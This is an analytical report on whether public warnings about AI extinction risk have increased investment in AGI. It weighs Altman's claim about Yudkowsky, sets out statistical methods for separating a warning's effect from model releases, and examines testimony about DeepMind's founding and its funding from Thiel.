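# Do public warnings about AI risk increase investment and interest in AGI?

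## The claim that warnings advertise AGI

Since 2014, scientists, writers and some heads of AI companies have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, including causing human extinction. Most of these warnings concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

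Not everyone accepts this vocabulary. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, calls AGI and superintelligence hypothetical and objects to people who treat their arrival as settled. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that some critics of the AI industry also apply "existential" to threats to particular individuals or communities.

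A warning, in this report, is a public statement whose stated purpose is to alert people to severe danger from advanced AI. Some people think warnings backfire by advertising AGI. They argue that anyone who says AGI could wipe out humanity also implies that it is enormously powerful and may be close, and that some of the audience will want to own it. This alleged process is called the awareness mechanism.

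### Altman's post of February 2023

The boldest version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has worked on aligning AGI with human interests since 2001, according to TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Few people have warned about AI for longer or in starker terms. Altman's post, reproduced in Smoking Robot's newsletter item *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), gives three reasons: Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, he helped the London lab DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and he was "critical in the decision to start openai".

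These reasons are not equally good evidence. Altman can speak first-hand about his own interest in AGI, and probably about his friends' interest, but it is less clear what prompted it. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI, and turned to its dangers only later. People who became interested through his earliest writing were therefore responding to enthusiasm for AI, not warnings about it.

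Altman's account of DeepMind was second-hand, and others knew more about it. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. That private introduction may have sped up AGI considerably, but it is poor evidence about the effects of publishing a warning.

The remark about OpenAI is the most relevant to the awareness mechanism, because Altman co-founded the company and took part in the decision. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. So Yudkowsky's influence presumably came through his writing and through other people who had read it, as the mechanism requires. But "critical" is vague. It could mean that OpenAI would not exist without Yudkowsky, or only that the founders often discussed his arguments.

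Altman's ranking puts Yudkowsky above the researchers who made neural networks work, and nobody can check it because nobody knows what would have happened without him. Altman's tone is also hard to read. Later the same month he posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes, and according to the blog item *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), the feuding over AI may be milder than it looks.

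### From a warning to a lab

For a warning to speed up AGI, several things have to happen in order:

1. Somebody publishes a warning.
2. People notice it, including some with money, technical skill or political access.
3. Some of those people come to believe that AGI is powerful and near.
4. Some of the believers found a lab, invest in one, or press a government to race, meaning to speed up development in order to get there before a rival.

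The easiest step to document is that warnings attract attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their strongest systems. Bristow and colleagues report that it drew over 30,000 signatories and significant media attention. According to TIME, Yudkowsky's essay that same month prompted discussion in the White House press briefing room. By July, existential risk was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, as Price and Connelly (2023) observed in *Nature and the Machines*. But the claim also requires that AI would have received less attention without the warnings. Reporters were already writing about AI daily that spring, and the letter may have taken the place of other AI stories.

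Changing the audience's beliefs is harder, because a warning must make AGI seem more powerful and nearer than the products on sale already do. Someone who has used GPT-4 hardly needs an open letter to learn that AI is impressive, and the idea of a machine that turns on its makers has been in films since at least 1968, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out. But in 2010 or 2014 there was no chatbot to try, AGI was by Altman's account far outside the Overton window (the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss), and a curious investor might have had only a book or an essay to go on. The mechanism is therefore more plausible for early warnings than for later ones.

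The content of a warning also matters. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that gives no date and describes no capability, so the audience has to infer from the word "extinction" that AI must be powerful. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario that is almost entirely about dates and capabilities. If warnings persuade people that AGI is near, *AI 2027* should be far more persuasive than the extinction statement.

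The last step requires the audience to believe that AGI will be powerful and pursue it despite the warning that it is dangerous. Someone who believes both claims has a reason to stay out of AI or lobby for a ban. But people can believe in the power and discount the danger. They can also take the danger entirely seriously and conclude that careful people had better build AGI first, in which case a more convincing warning does more damage. Here too, their contribution must add to what would have happened anyway. An investor who buys shares that another investor would have bought at the same price has not moved AGI any closer.

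The claim that warnings advertise AGI has a broad form, in which warnings move capital and public opinion at large, and a narrow form, in which they moved a handful of founders and funders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book reaches 100,000 readers, one in ten changes their mind about how near AGI is, and one in a thousand of those starts building or funding it as a result. Those ten people would be too few to show up in funding totals, but they could still matter enormously if one of them founded an organization like OpenAI. Aggregate figures can therefore count against the broad form without ruling out the narrow one. The main evidence for the narrow form is what the founders and funders have said and written.

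"Warnings caused the AGI race" can also mean two very different things. Take some outcome, such as the founding of a lab. Let *T*₁ be the date on which it happened and *T*₀ the date on which it would have happened had nobody issued the warning. The warning's effect on timing is the difference:

acceleration = *T*₀ − *T*₁

The warning caused the lab in the full sense if *T*₀ is never, meaning that no similar lab would have started without it. The warning brought the lab forward if *T*₀ is a later date, perhaps only months later, and delayed it if *T*₀ is earlier. Altman's remark about OpenAI fits either of the first two cases. OpenAI started in December 2015. If somebody else would have started a similar lab in 2016, Yudkowsky could have been critical to the decision and still have brought AGI forward by less than a year.

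Warnings may also have changed who builds AGI without changing when it arrives. Some researchers and funders who work on catastrophic risk from AI had expected AGI to come from finance or an ordinary large technology company. They see it as an improvement that DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders at least talked about the danger, took the lead instead.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known statement of this claim after Altman's appeared in a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*. Price and Connelly's reply quotes its headline as "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bristow and colleagues cite the editorial for the view that talk of existential risk encourages investment because it supports the belief that AI will be extremely powerful, which fuels global races for the most powerful systems. They give no figures and cite no other source for this view. There is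 also a published rebuttal, based on the funding record.

Under the heading that the existential risk narrative "has corporate value", Bristow and colleagues list investment among several benefits that critics say it brings to AI companies. Critics say the narrative also makes a company's technology sound sophisticated, helps with recruitment by making the work sound important, gives executives influence over regulators, and can draw attention away from copyright, surveillance and pay. Bristow and colleagues add that well-meaning academics and campaigners may unintentionally promote corporate interests in this way. Some critics accuse company heads of deliberately talking up extinction as marketing, which is a claim about their motives rather than about the effects of the warnings.

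Critics often combine claims that need different evidence. On the day of the extinction statement, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the statement "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" while committing AI leaders to nothing. This is the awareness mechanism, or at least its belief step. Loi and colleagues make the weaker claim that a focus on long-term risk is convenient for companies because it threatens neither current business models nor investor returns. They argue that if AI stays controllable, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. This would make the message harmless to investors, but it doesn't show that the message attracts them.

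Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, object instead that science-fiction dangers distract from the harms AI does today. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* covers a paper by ethicists who make the same objection. They may be right, but that would not show that warnings have led anyone to invest more in AGI.

Some people in the AI safety community worry that their own warnings sped up AI development. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, relayed the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of the community's concern had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI progress. Berger did not endorse this view, but he said raising awareness could have done harm in this way and that he had seen little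 grappling with the possibility. Yudkowsky himself wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

These insiders have no product to defend and don't dispute the idea of existential risk, so their testimony carries some weight. But it mostly concerns a few founders, which is the narrow form of the claim. After ChatGPT, some of them also argued that safety-minded people had started the race by building labs whose products then attracted billions of dollars. In that argument, the products attract the money, and warnings contribute only through whatever part they played in the founding of the labs years earlier.

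### The age of the concern

Defenders of the warnings often reply, correctly, that concern about AI is decades older than the companies said to profit from it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000, DeepMind in November 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic, another leading lab, in 2021. One person who joined the people near San Francisco who worried seriously about AI recalls that they still numbered only about twenty in 2009. In a 2016 survey of AI experts, six years before ChatGPT, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

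These dates refute the idea that AI companies invented the danger. They don't count against the awareness mechanism, which requires the warnings to come first. If anything, they fit the narrow form, because a tiny circle was writing about AGI when almost nobody else was, and according to Altman its readers included the founders of a major lab.

### Warnings and rival events

Capability releases, meaning published models or results that show what AI can do, are the main alternative to warnings as an explanation for people's interest in AGI. The table lists the main warnings from 2014 to 2025 alongside the most important releases.

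| Date | Event | Kind | Content and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Atari result | Release | A DeepMind program learns to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score |
| April 2014 | Article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek | Warning | Three physicists and a leading computer scientist: in the long term, AI's impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all |
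| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Warning | Book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how a superintelligence might arise and escape control |
| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research | Warning | Future of Life Institute: call for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial"; signatories include Hawking, Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Release | DeepMind's program beats the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
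| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Release | OpenAI's chatbot, free to the public |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Release | OpenAI's much stronger successor model |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Warning | Future of Life Institute: stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; signatories include Musk and Steve Wozniak |
| 29 March 2023 | Yudkowsky's *Time* essay | Warning | The pause letter does not go far enough; shut down all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely |
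| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton's resignation | Warning | A pioneer of neural networks makes public his departure from Google and speaks about the dangers |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Warning | Center for AI Safety: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war; signatories include Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
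| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Release | A Chinese company's openly available model, close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost |
| 3 April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Warning | Scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors: superhuman AI within a few years, with human extinction in one of two endings |
| 16 September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Warning | Book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calling for an international halt |
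| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Warning | Future of Life Institute: prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support; signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Wozniak |

The extinction statement differed from the pause letter as much in its signatories as in its wording. Meyer noted that several company leaders who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, signed the statement, but that Musk, Wozniak and everyone at Meta were absent. Brauner and Chan (2023) record in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 AI professors also supported it. For an investor, the statement would have been better evidence than the pause letter that insiders believed in their own technology.

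Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before the earliest warning in the table, so none of these warnings can account for DeepMind's founding or sale. Altman's remark about its funding must be based on older and much more obscure talk. Hawking and his co-authors were reacting to money already being spent when they wrote in 2014 that an "arms race" in information technology, with unprecedented investment behind it, was under way.

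The 2023 warnings are even harder to separate from other AI news. Four appeared within ten weeks, and the pause letter, whose organisers used GPT-4 as their yardstick, came eight days after GPT-4's release. Comparing AI investment before and after those warnings therefore also means comparing it before and after GPT-4. On the day of the extinction statement, Meyer's newsletter reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had reached a market value of a trillion dollars. A similar overlap occurred in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered a former OpenAI researcher's public alarm about the race to AGI in the same article as American investors' fears about DeepSeek. The three later warnings of 2025 were further from any release in the table, but by then companies were releasing new models so often that no month passed without one.

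## How a warning's effect can be separated from other causes

Warnings about AI and investment in AGI have both multiplied since 2014. The warnings may have attracted the money, but the same events prompt both, so both would be expected to grow even if the warnings had no effect.

Picture a diagram with three boxes, labelled "release", "warning" and "investment", and four arrows between them:

- **Release → investment.** A new model shows investors what AI can do and what they could sell.
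- **Release → warning.** The same model alarms people who already worry about AI.
- **Investment → warning.** Money pouring into AI makes a dangerous race look more likely, so people speak up.
- **Warning → investment.** This is the awareness mechanism, and the only arrow in dispute.

An AI release can be a confounder, meaning that it causes both a warning and a rise in investment or interest in AGI. The warning and the rise would then occur together even if the warning had no effect. Causation can also run the other way, when earlier investment helps cause the warning.

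The pause letter of March 2023 illustrates both problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and gives the labs' "out-of-control race" in recent months as a reason to stop. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was about to join that race. A commenter on *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a forum post sharing the letter, later quoted a mid-April news report that Musk was planning a rival to OpenAI. According to that report, he had incorporated the company on 9 March, before either the letter or GPT-4 came out. Dating the company by its press coverage would therefore wrongly place it after the letter.

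A warning's effect is harder to separate from other causes over longer periods, because earlier warnings may have helped produce those causes. If the warnings of 2014 and 2015 contributed to the founding of OpenAI, then ChatGPT is partly an effect of those warnings, and a researcher who adjusts for ChatGPT will also remove part of their effect. Researchers can therefore use data from 2023 to test only the effect of that year's warnings, taking the existing labs as given.

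### Interrupted time series

Nobody can randomly assign some economies to receive an open letter. When an event reaches everyone at once, researchers often use an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before the event and tests whether the level or slope changes after it. The equation below follows the one in Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, with one more term for a model release:

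*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*W*ₜ + β₃(*t* − *T*)*W*ₜ + β₄*R*ₜ + εₜ

Applied to monthly AI funding, the terms mean the following:

- *Y*ₜ is the funding in month *t*.
- β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the trend, the amount by which funding was already growing each month.
- *W*ₜ is 0 before the warning and 1 from month *T*, when the warning appears. β₂ is the sudden jump in funding at that point.
- β₃ is the change in slope, or how much faster funding grows per month after the warning than before it.
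- *R*ₜ is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, so β₄ is the jump that the release causes.
- εₜ is everything else that moves funding in month *t*.

The warning's effect in any later month is β₂ + β₃(*t* − *T*). The other terms give the counterfactual, an estimate of what funding would have been without the warning.

GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023 and the pause letter was published on 22 March, so in monthly data *W*ₜ and *R*ₜ are both 0 through February and both 1 from March on. If funding jumps by $5 billion, the equation fits equally well whether GPT-4 added $5 billion and the letter had no effect, GPT-4 had no effect and the letter added $5 billion, or GPT-4 added $8 billion and the letter reduced funding by $3 billion. We can estimate only the sum β₂ + β₄ from these data. More years of monthly data wouldn't help, because the two variables would still be identical.

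Estimating a separate change in slope for each event takes even more observations. Van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, point out that researchers need at least two observations between two events to estimate a change in slope there. Their own data on Dutch pupils' maths scores fell short of this, because the pupils took only one test between the first and second Covid lockdowns. Even with 42,633 pupils in the cohort, adding a separate jump for the second lockdown moved the estimated change in slope from −7.3 to −1.5.

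Daily data probably can't fully solve this. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, but people probably first saw it about a week later. Stein-Perlman's post is from 29 March, a comment on it mentions a broken embargo, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says that Bengio, the institute's founder, signed on 29 March. A daily study that used 22 March would look for the effect a week too early. Using 29 March puts the letter further from GPT-4 but on the same day as Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, and no daily series can separate those two. Printed dates can be wrong by more than a week. The Future of Life Institute's website dates its superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, a month before the public launch.

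### Event studies

For assets that trade every day, researchers can use an event study, which compares an asset's return around an event with the return they would expect from the wider market. McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, set out the standard version. For a given share on a given day:

abnormal return = *r* − (*a* + *b* × *m*)

Here *r* is the share's actual return (the percentage change in its price) and *m* is the market's return. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the share usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate them from an earlier period, such as 250 to 50 days before the event. Suppose a chipmaker has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5. On a day when the market rises 1%, its share should rise 1.5%. If the share rises 4% instead, the abnormal return is 2.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

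According to McWilliams and Siegel, attributing that 2.5% to a warning requires three assumptions: prices absorb new information quickly, traders did not see the event coming, and nothing else relevant happened in the same window. They consider the last assumption perhaps the most critical, and it becomes less believable as the window gets longer. A window of 15 trading days on either side of 22 March 2023, from the start of March to mid-April, includes the release of GPT-4, Yudkowsky's essay and the collapse on 10 March of Silicon Valley Bank, a major lender to start-ups.

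Subtracting the market's return doesn't solve this problem. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, the day after the US government announced sweeping tariffs. The subtraction would remove the general fall in share prices, but not the extra fall for companies that depend on imported chips and servers.

Very short windows avoid most confounders but miss slow or early reactions. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that commentators attributed Nvidia's crash of 27 January 2025 to DeepSeek-R1, which had come out a week earlier. If such a closely watched share can take a week to react, a price movement on the day of a warning may be a late response to a model released the week before. News can also get out early. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study US bond yields around model releases and start their windows weeks before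 each release, partly because outsiders sometimes get early access. The evaluation group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

### Placebo dates

Markets and funding totals fluctuate all the time, so a jump after a warning means little until researchers know how often similar jumps occur without one. They can estimate this by checking for jumps after placebo dates, on which no event took place.

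Andrews and Farboodi draw random trading days from each calendar year, as many as there were real releases that year, and rerun their whole analysis as if those were the release dates. They do this 5,000 times. If only a tiny share of the fake sets of dates produce a movement as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. This test assumes that release dates are effectively random, but labs may time their releases in response to each other. So they also run a test that keeps the pattern of dates intact and shifts the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

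The choice of test can change the result. For ten-year US government bonds and a window of 30 trading days on either side, the p-value is 0.04 with random dates, which most researchers would count as a finding, but 0.19 with the sliding test, which is too high to count. The gap is partly because the sliding test has to leave out the most recent releases.

Random dates are the wrong comparison for warnings. The letter of 22 March 2023 was a response to GPT-4, so its timing was not random. If AI shares rose more after the letter than after 5,000 random days, that would show that something happened in late March, but not whether the letter or GPT-4 caused the rise. A better placebo is the same number of days after another major release that no prominent warning followed. If AI shares usually rise in the second week after such a release, a similar rise after the letter is little evidence that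 the warning had an effect.

*The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme*, an evaluation of the boxes of supplies that Scotland gives to new parents, uses two more checks that would work for AI warnings. The researchers pretended that the scheme had started 8, 16, 24 or 48 weeks earlier or later than it did, because a real effect should fade as the pretend date moves away from the true one. They also used negative controls, which are outcomes that probably suffer from the same biases but that the scheme couldn't have affected, such as smoking during pregnancy. For AI funding, a good negative control would be deals that investors signed before a warning but announced afterwards. If those deals rise along with the others, the warning isn't the reason for the increase.

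### Comparison groups

Researchers can also estimate the counterfactual from a group that the warning did not reach. The simplest method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the change in the group of interest. Suppose monthly funding for AI start-ups rises from $4 billion to $9 billion after a warning, while biotech funding rises from $3 billion to $4 billion. The estimated effect is (9 − 4) − (4 − 3) = $4 billion per month.

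The danger of leaving out a comparison group is well known in medicine. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a project in which respected doctors urged their colleagues to prescribe better drugs after heart attacks. Prescribing improved, but it also improved in the control hospitals, where nobody had urged doctors to change.

Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) explain in *Are We in Control?* that difference-in-differences assumes the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the intervention. A controlled interrupted time series allows the groups to have different trends beforehand, but assumes that any later change in the comparison group would also have happened in the other group without the intervention. They warn that researchers often cannot detect when the assumption about trends is false.

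That assumption is false for AI. Biotech is a reasonable guide to how interest rates and the general mood affected start-ups, but GPT-4 helped AI companies much more than biotech companies, so the $4 billion in the example still includes GPT-4's effect. Investors might also have moved money out of biotech and into AI, in which case the subtraction counts the same dollars twice. A researcher needs a comparison group that knew about GPT-4 but not about the pause letter. Investors in countries where the letter got little coverage might work, though they may differ in other ways.

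### How large an effect would show up

Suppose someone solved all of these problems and found a warning that nothing else overlapped with. They would still need enough data to see its effect. With invented numbers, let monthly AI funding vary around a steady level with a standard deviation of $3 billion, and compare the six months before the warning with the six months after. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the two averages typically strays by chance, is:

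√(3²/6 + 3²/6) = √3 ≈ 1.7 billion dollars

By convention, researchers report an effect if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which produces a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true jump must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × √3 ≈ $4.85 billion a month.

The study would usually miss smaller effects. If the warning added $2 billion a month, or $24 billion over a year, the study would detect it only about one time in five. An estimate of exactly zero would come with a 95% confidence interval from −$3.4 billion to +$3.4 billion, so the warning could still have raised or lowered monthly investment by billions. A null result in data like these is therefore very weak evidence about whether warnings raise investment. To detect a jump of $1 billion a month reliably, the researcher would need about 141 months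 of data on each side of the warning, or nearly twelve years.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that funding has no trend. If the researcher also has to estimate the slopes before and after the warning, as in the full equation above, the standard error roughly doubles to $3.5 billion, and the jump would have to be nearly $10 billion.

The calculation also assumes that the months are independent, but good months tend to follow good months. A high price for one lab encourages investors to pay more for the next, low interest rates last for years, and a large deal can arrive in instalments. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and measure it with a number ρ between −1 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error in the simple comparison rises from $1.7 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the smallest jump that the study would reliably find rises from $4.9 billion to about $6.9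 billion. If the warning had no effect, a researcher who ignored autocorrelation would still find one about one time in six, instead of one in twenty.

Correcting for autocorrelation is hard in a short series. Turner and colleagues simulated series of 6 to 100 points and found that every method they tried underestimated autocorrelation, which made confidence intervals too narrow. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, found that series of ten points gave consistently unreliable results. With an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.5, even series of 20 points needed a jump of 30% for an 80% chance of detection. The random noise in Linden's simulated data was only about a tenth of the starting level. AI funding is much noisier because a single deal can dominate a month.

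There have been only about a dozen prominent warnings since 2014, so a study that pools them has a sample of about a dozen. Daily search counts and share prices provide many more observations of the outcome, but they don't increase that sample.

### Where the two explanations differ

The idea that warnings attract investment and the idea that releases do so predict the same overall rise. They disagree about the details:

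| What to look at | If warnings attract the money | If releases attract it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A jump on the day the public learns of the warning | A jump around the release, and nothing extra at the warning |
| Where the money goes | Mainly to labs that are trying to build AGI | Also to companies that sell ordinary AI products |
| Who responds | People who saw the warning, more than similar people who didn't | Both groups about equally |
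| Warnings with no release nearby | Investment rises anyway | Investment stays on trend |

Timing works best for outcomes that can change within hours, such as searches and share prices. It works badly for private funding, because investors can negotiate for months before they announce anything, and worse for decisions to start a company, because founders may think about a book for years first.

Where the money goes can be evidence against a warning's effect, but not for it. If most of it goes to companies that sell customer-service software, fear of superintelligence is an unlikely motive. But money for OpenAI could come from that fear or from ordinary commercial interest, because OpenAI is trying to build AGI and also made ChatGPT.

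People who read open letters about AI were probably more interested in AI to begin with, so comparing them with people who didn't read the letters doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. An experiment can fix this by showing the warning to a random half of the participants. This would be the most reliable test of whether warnings change beliefs, but it would provide weaker evidence about investment, because the participants are rarely people who could invest a billion dollars in a lab.

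That leaves the few warnings that came at a quiet time. Andrews and Farboodi list 30 dates of major releases between November 2022 and December 2025, 16 of them in 2025 alone. Björkegren, who includes more labs but stops in August 2025, lists 47 releases. Neither list has a release between 14 March and 11 July 2023, and both Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement came in that gap. They are probably the best test cases among the warnings of 2023, though other news still makes their effects harder to isolate. Google announced its PaLM 2 model, which is on neither list, on 10 May, and Nvidia published a surprisingly high sales forecast on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement.

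The 2014 warnings came before any chatbot that could also explain a rise in interest or investment, but any effect they had would show up in particular people's decisions and not in monthly totals.

### What founders can and cannot testify to

None of the statistical methods can detect one person reading a book and starting a company, so the evidence for such cases is testimony. Testimony can establish that a founder read a particular warning before deciding to start the company, and that the founder talked about it at the time. Emails and diaries from the period are much better evidence than interviews ten years later.

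One reason is that hindsight can distort memory. Someone who now runs a famous AI lab may easily remember the book that seems to have led them there and forget the job offer, the friend or the promising result that mattered as much.

Self-interest is another possible cause, but it is hard to identify because "I started this company because I was worried about humanity" sounds better than "I thought I would get rich" or "I couldn't stand my rival being first". Musk's motive for signing the pause letter, for example, is unclear. A Forbes article that a commenter quoted under Stein-Perlman's post suggested that Musk wanted everyone to pause because he had fallen far behind in AI. He could also have sincerely feared AGI and wanted to build it himself, as the awareness mechanism would predict.

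Founders may have a good idea whether they would have started their lab without the warning, but even an honest founder with a perfect memory has no special knowledge of whether somebody else would soon have started a similar one.

Interviews are also a biased sample. Journalists and historians interview people who founded AI labs, some of whom mention a warning, but they rarely interview the researchers and investors who read the same warning and decided to stay out of AI.

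## DeepMind's founding and first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped them get funded is easier to check than the rest of his post, because two recent biographies cover the same events: Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), about Altman, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about Hassabis.

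### How the founders became interested in AGI

Hagey's account starts in 2000, when Yudkowsky gave a talk at Webmind, an AI start-up where Legg worked. The talk can't have been much later, because Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, according to *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, which Webmind's founder wrote a week afterwards (Goertzel, 2001). Yudkowsky was about 21 and still promoting superintelligence, which may have got Legg interested.

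But Yudkowsky was already thinking about safety. In an October 2000 mailing-list post, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) described pressing Ben Goertzel on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes. He wanted to convince Goertzel that an AI might become superhuman very rapidly, or at least that it made sense to design for that case. The post mentions written exchanges with Goertzel but no visit to Webmind, so the talk may have come later, in which case it probably touched on safety too. Still, safety advice from someone who wants AGI built quickly is not a warning in this report's sense, and a talk inside a company is not public.

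Legg himself credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME that he first put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028 after reading Kurzweil's largely enthusiastic book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. He took his forecast seriously enough to start a PhD in 2003. Legg was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. Both the book and the talk may have influenced him, but neither was mainly a warning.

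Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after warning about the dangers of machine superintelligence. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ends by arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power and that people should prepare in advance to avoid disaster. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk with the same title to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the final slide, on which Legg predicted that by the early 2020s some research groups would be running brain-like AI on the largest supercomputers, but nobody would have a practical theory of how to make it friendly.

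He also saw that spreading the alarm could backfire. In 2011, about a year after co-founding DeepMind, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and said there was too little awareness of it. But he thought that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies and governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race. His concern was a version of the awareness mechanism.

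Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 as researchers at University College London. According to Mallaby, they bonded over a lecture that year, though it is unclear whether this was the Halloween talk. Either way, Hassabis already wanted to build AGI. Mallaby told the podcaster Ferriss (2026) that Hassabis had been determined to do so since he was about 17, around 1993, when Yudkowsky was in his early teens. Hassabis became convinced it was possible after reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, from which he took the idea that computers would one day do whatever the human brain can.

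Worries about safety may have influenced how Hassabis wanted to build AGI more than whether he wanted to build it. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd", who expected machines to overtake human intelligence and transform the world. But he shared their assumption that AI would be safest if a single group developed it, and he imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre. His assumption resembles the argument that careful people should build AGI first. It gave him a reason to want DeepMind to lead, but his ambition to build AGI was much older.

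### The Singularity Summit and Thiel's money

The founders found their first investor through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. The Summit was not primarily a warning about AI. More than 800 people attended the 2009 event in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, lists speakers including Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and an expert on anti-aging science. Goertzel also spoke, on how to make AGI beneficial. Another speaker argued that AGI might be about ten years away and asked for a show of hands. Most of the audience disagreed with him, according to an attendee's account in Discover.

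Hassabis and Legg went to the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco to look for money. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. In that version, Hassabis caught the attention of Thiel, a strong chess player, with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch there. The two versions are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have introduced them before Hassabis made the chess remark.

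Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.25 million. Mallaby, who rounds the sum to $2 million, says it bought half the company.

By 2010 Yudkowsky was publicly warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, but DeepMind needed him for access to Thiel, which he provided. Thiel had been donating to Yudkowsky's institute for years, so he hardly needed Yudkowsky to tell him about AGI that weekend.

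In Mallaby's account, the danger of AI had little to do with why Founders Fund invested. Thiel told him that missionary entrepreneurs tend to have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was to build AGI. Luke Nosek, the partner who championed the deal, had backed SpaceX early and was looking for the next Elon Musk. The LessWrong review adds that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was so contrarian. The release of a more capable AI system doesn't explain the investment either, since Mallaby points out that AI in 2010 could not even recognise a photo of a cat.

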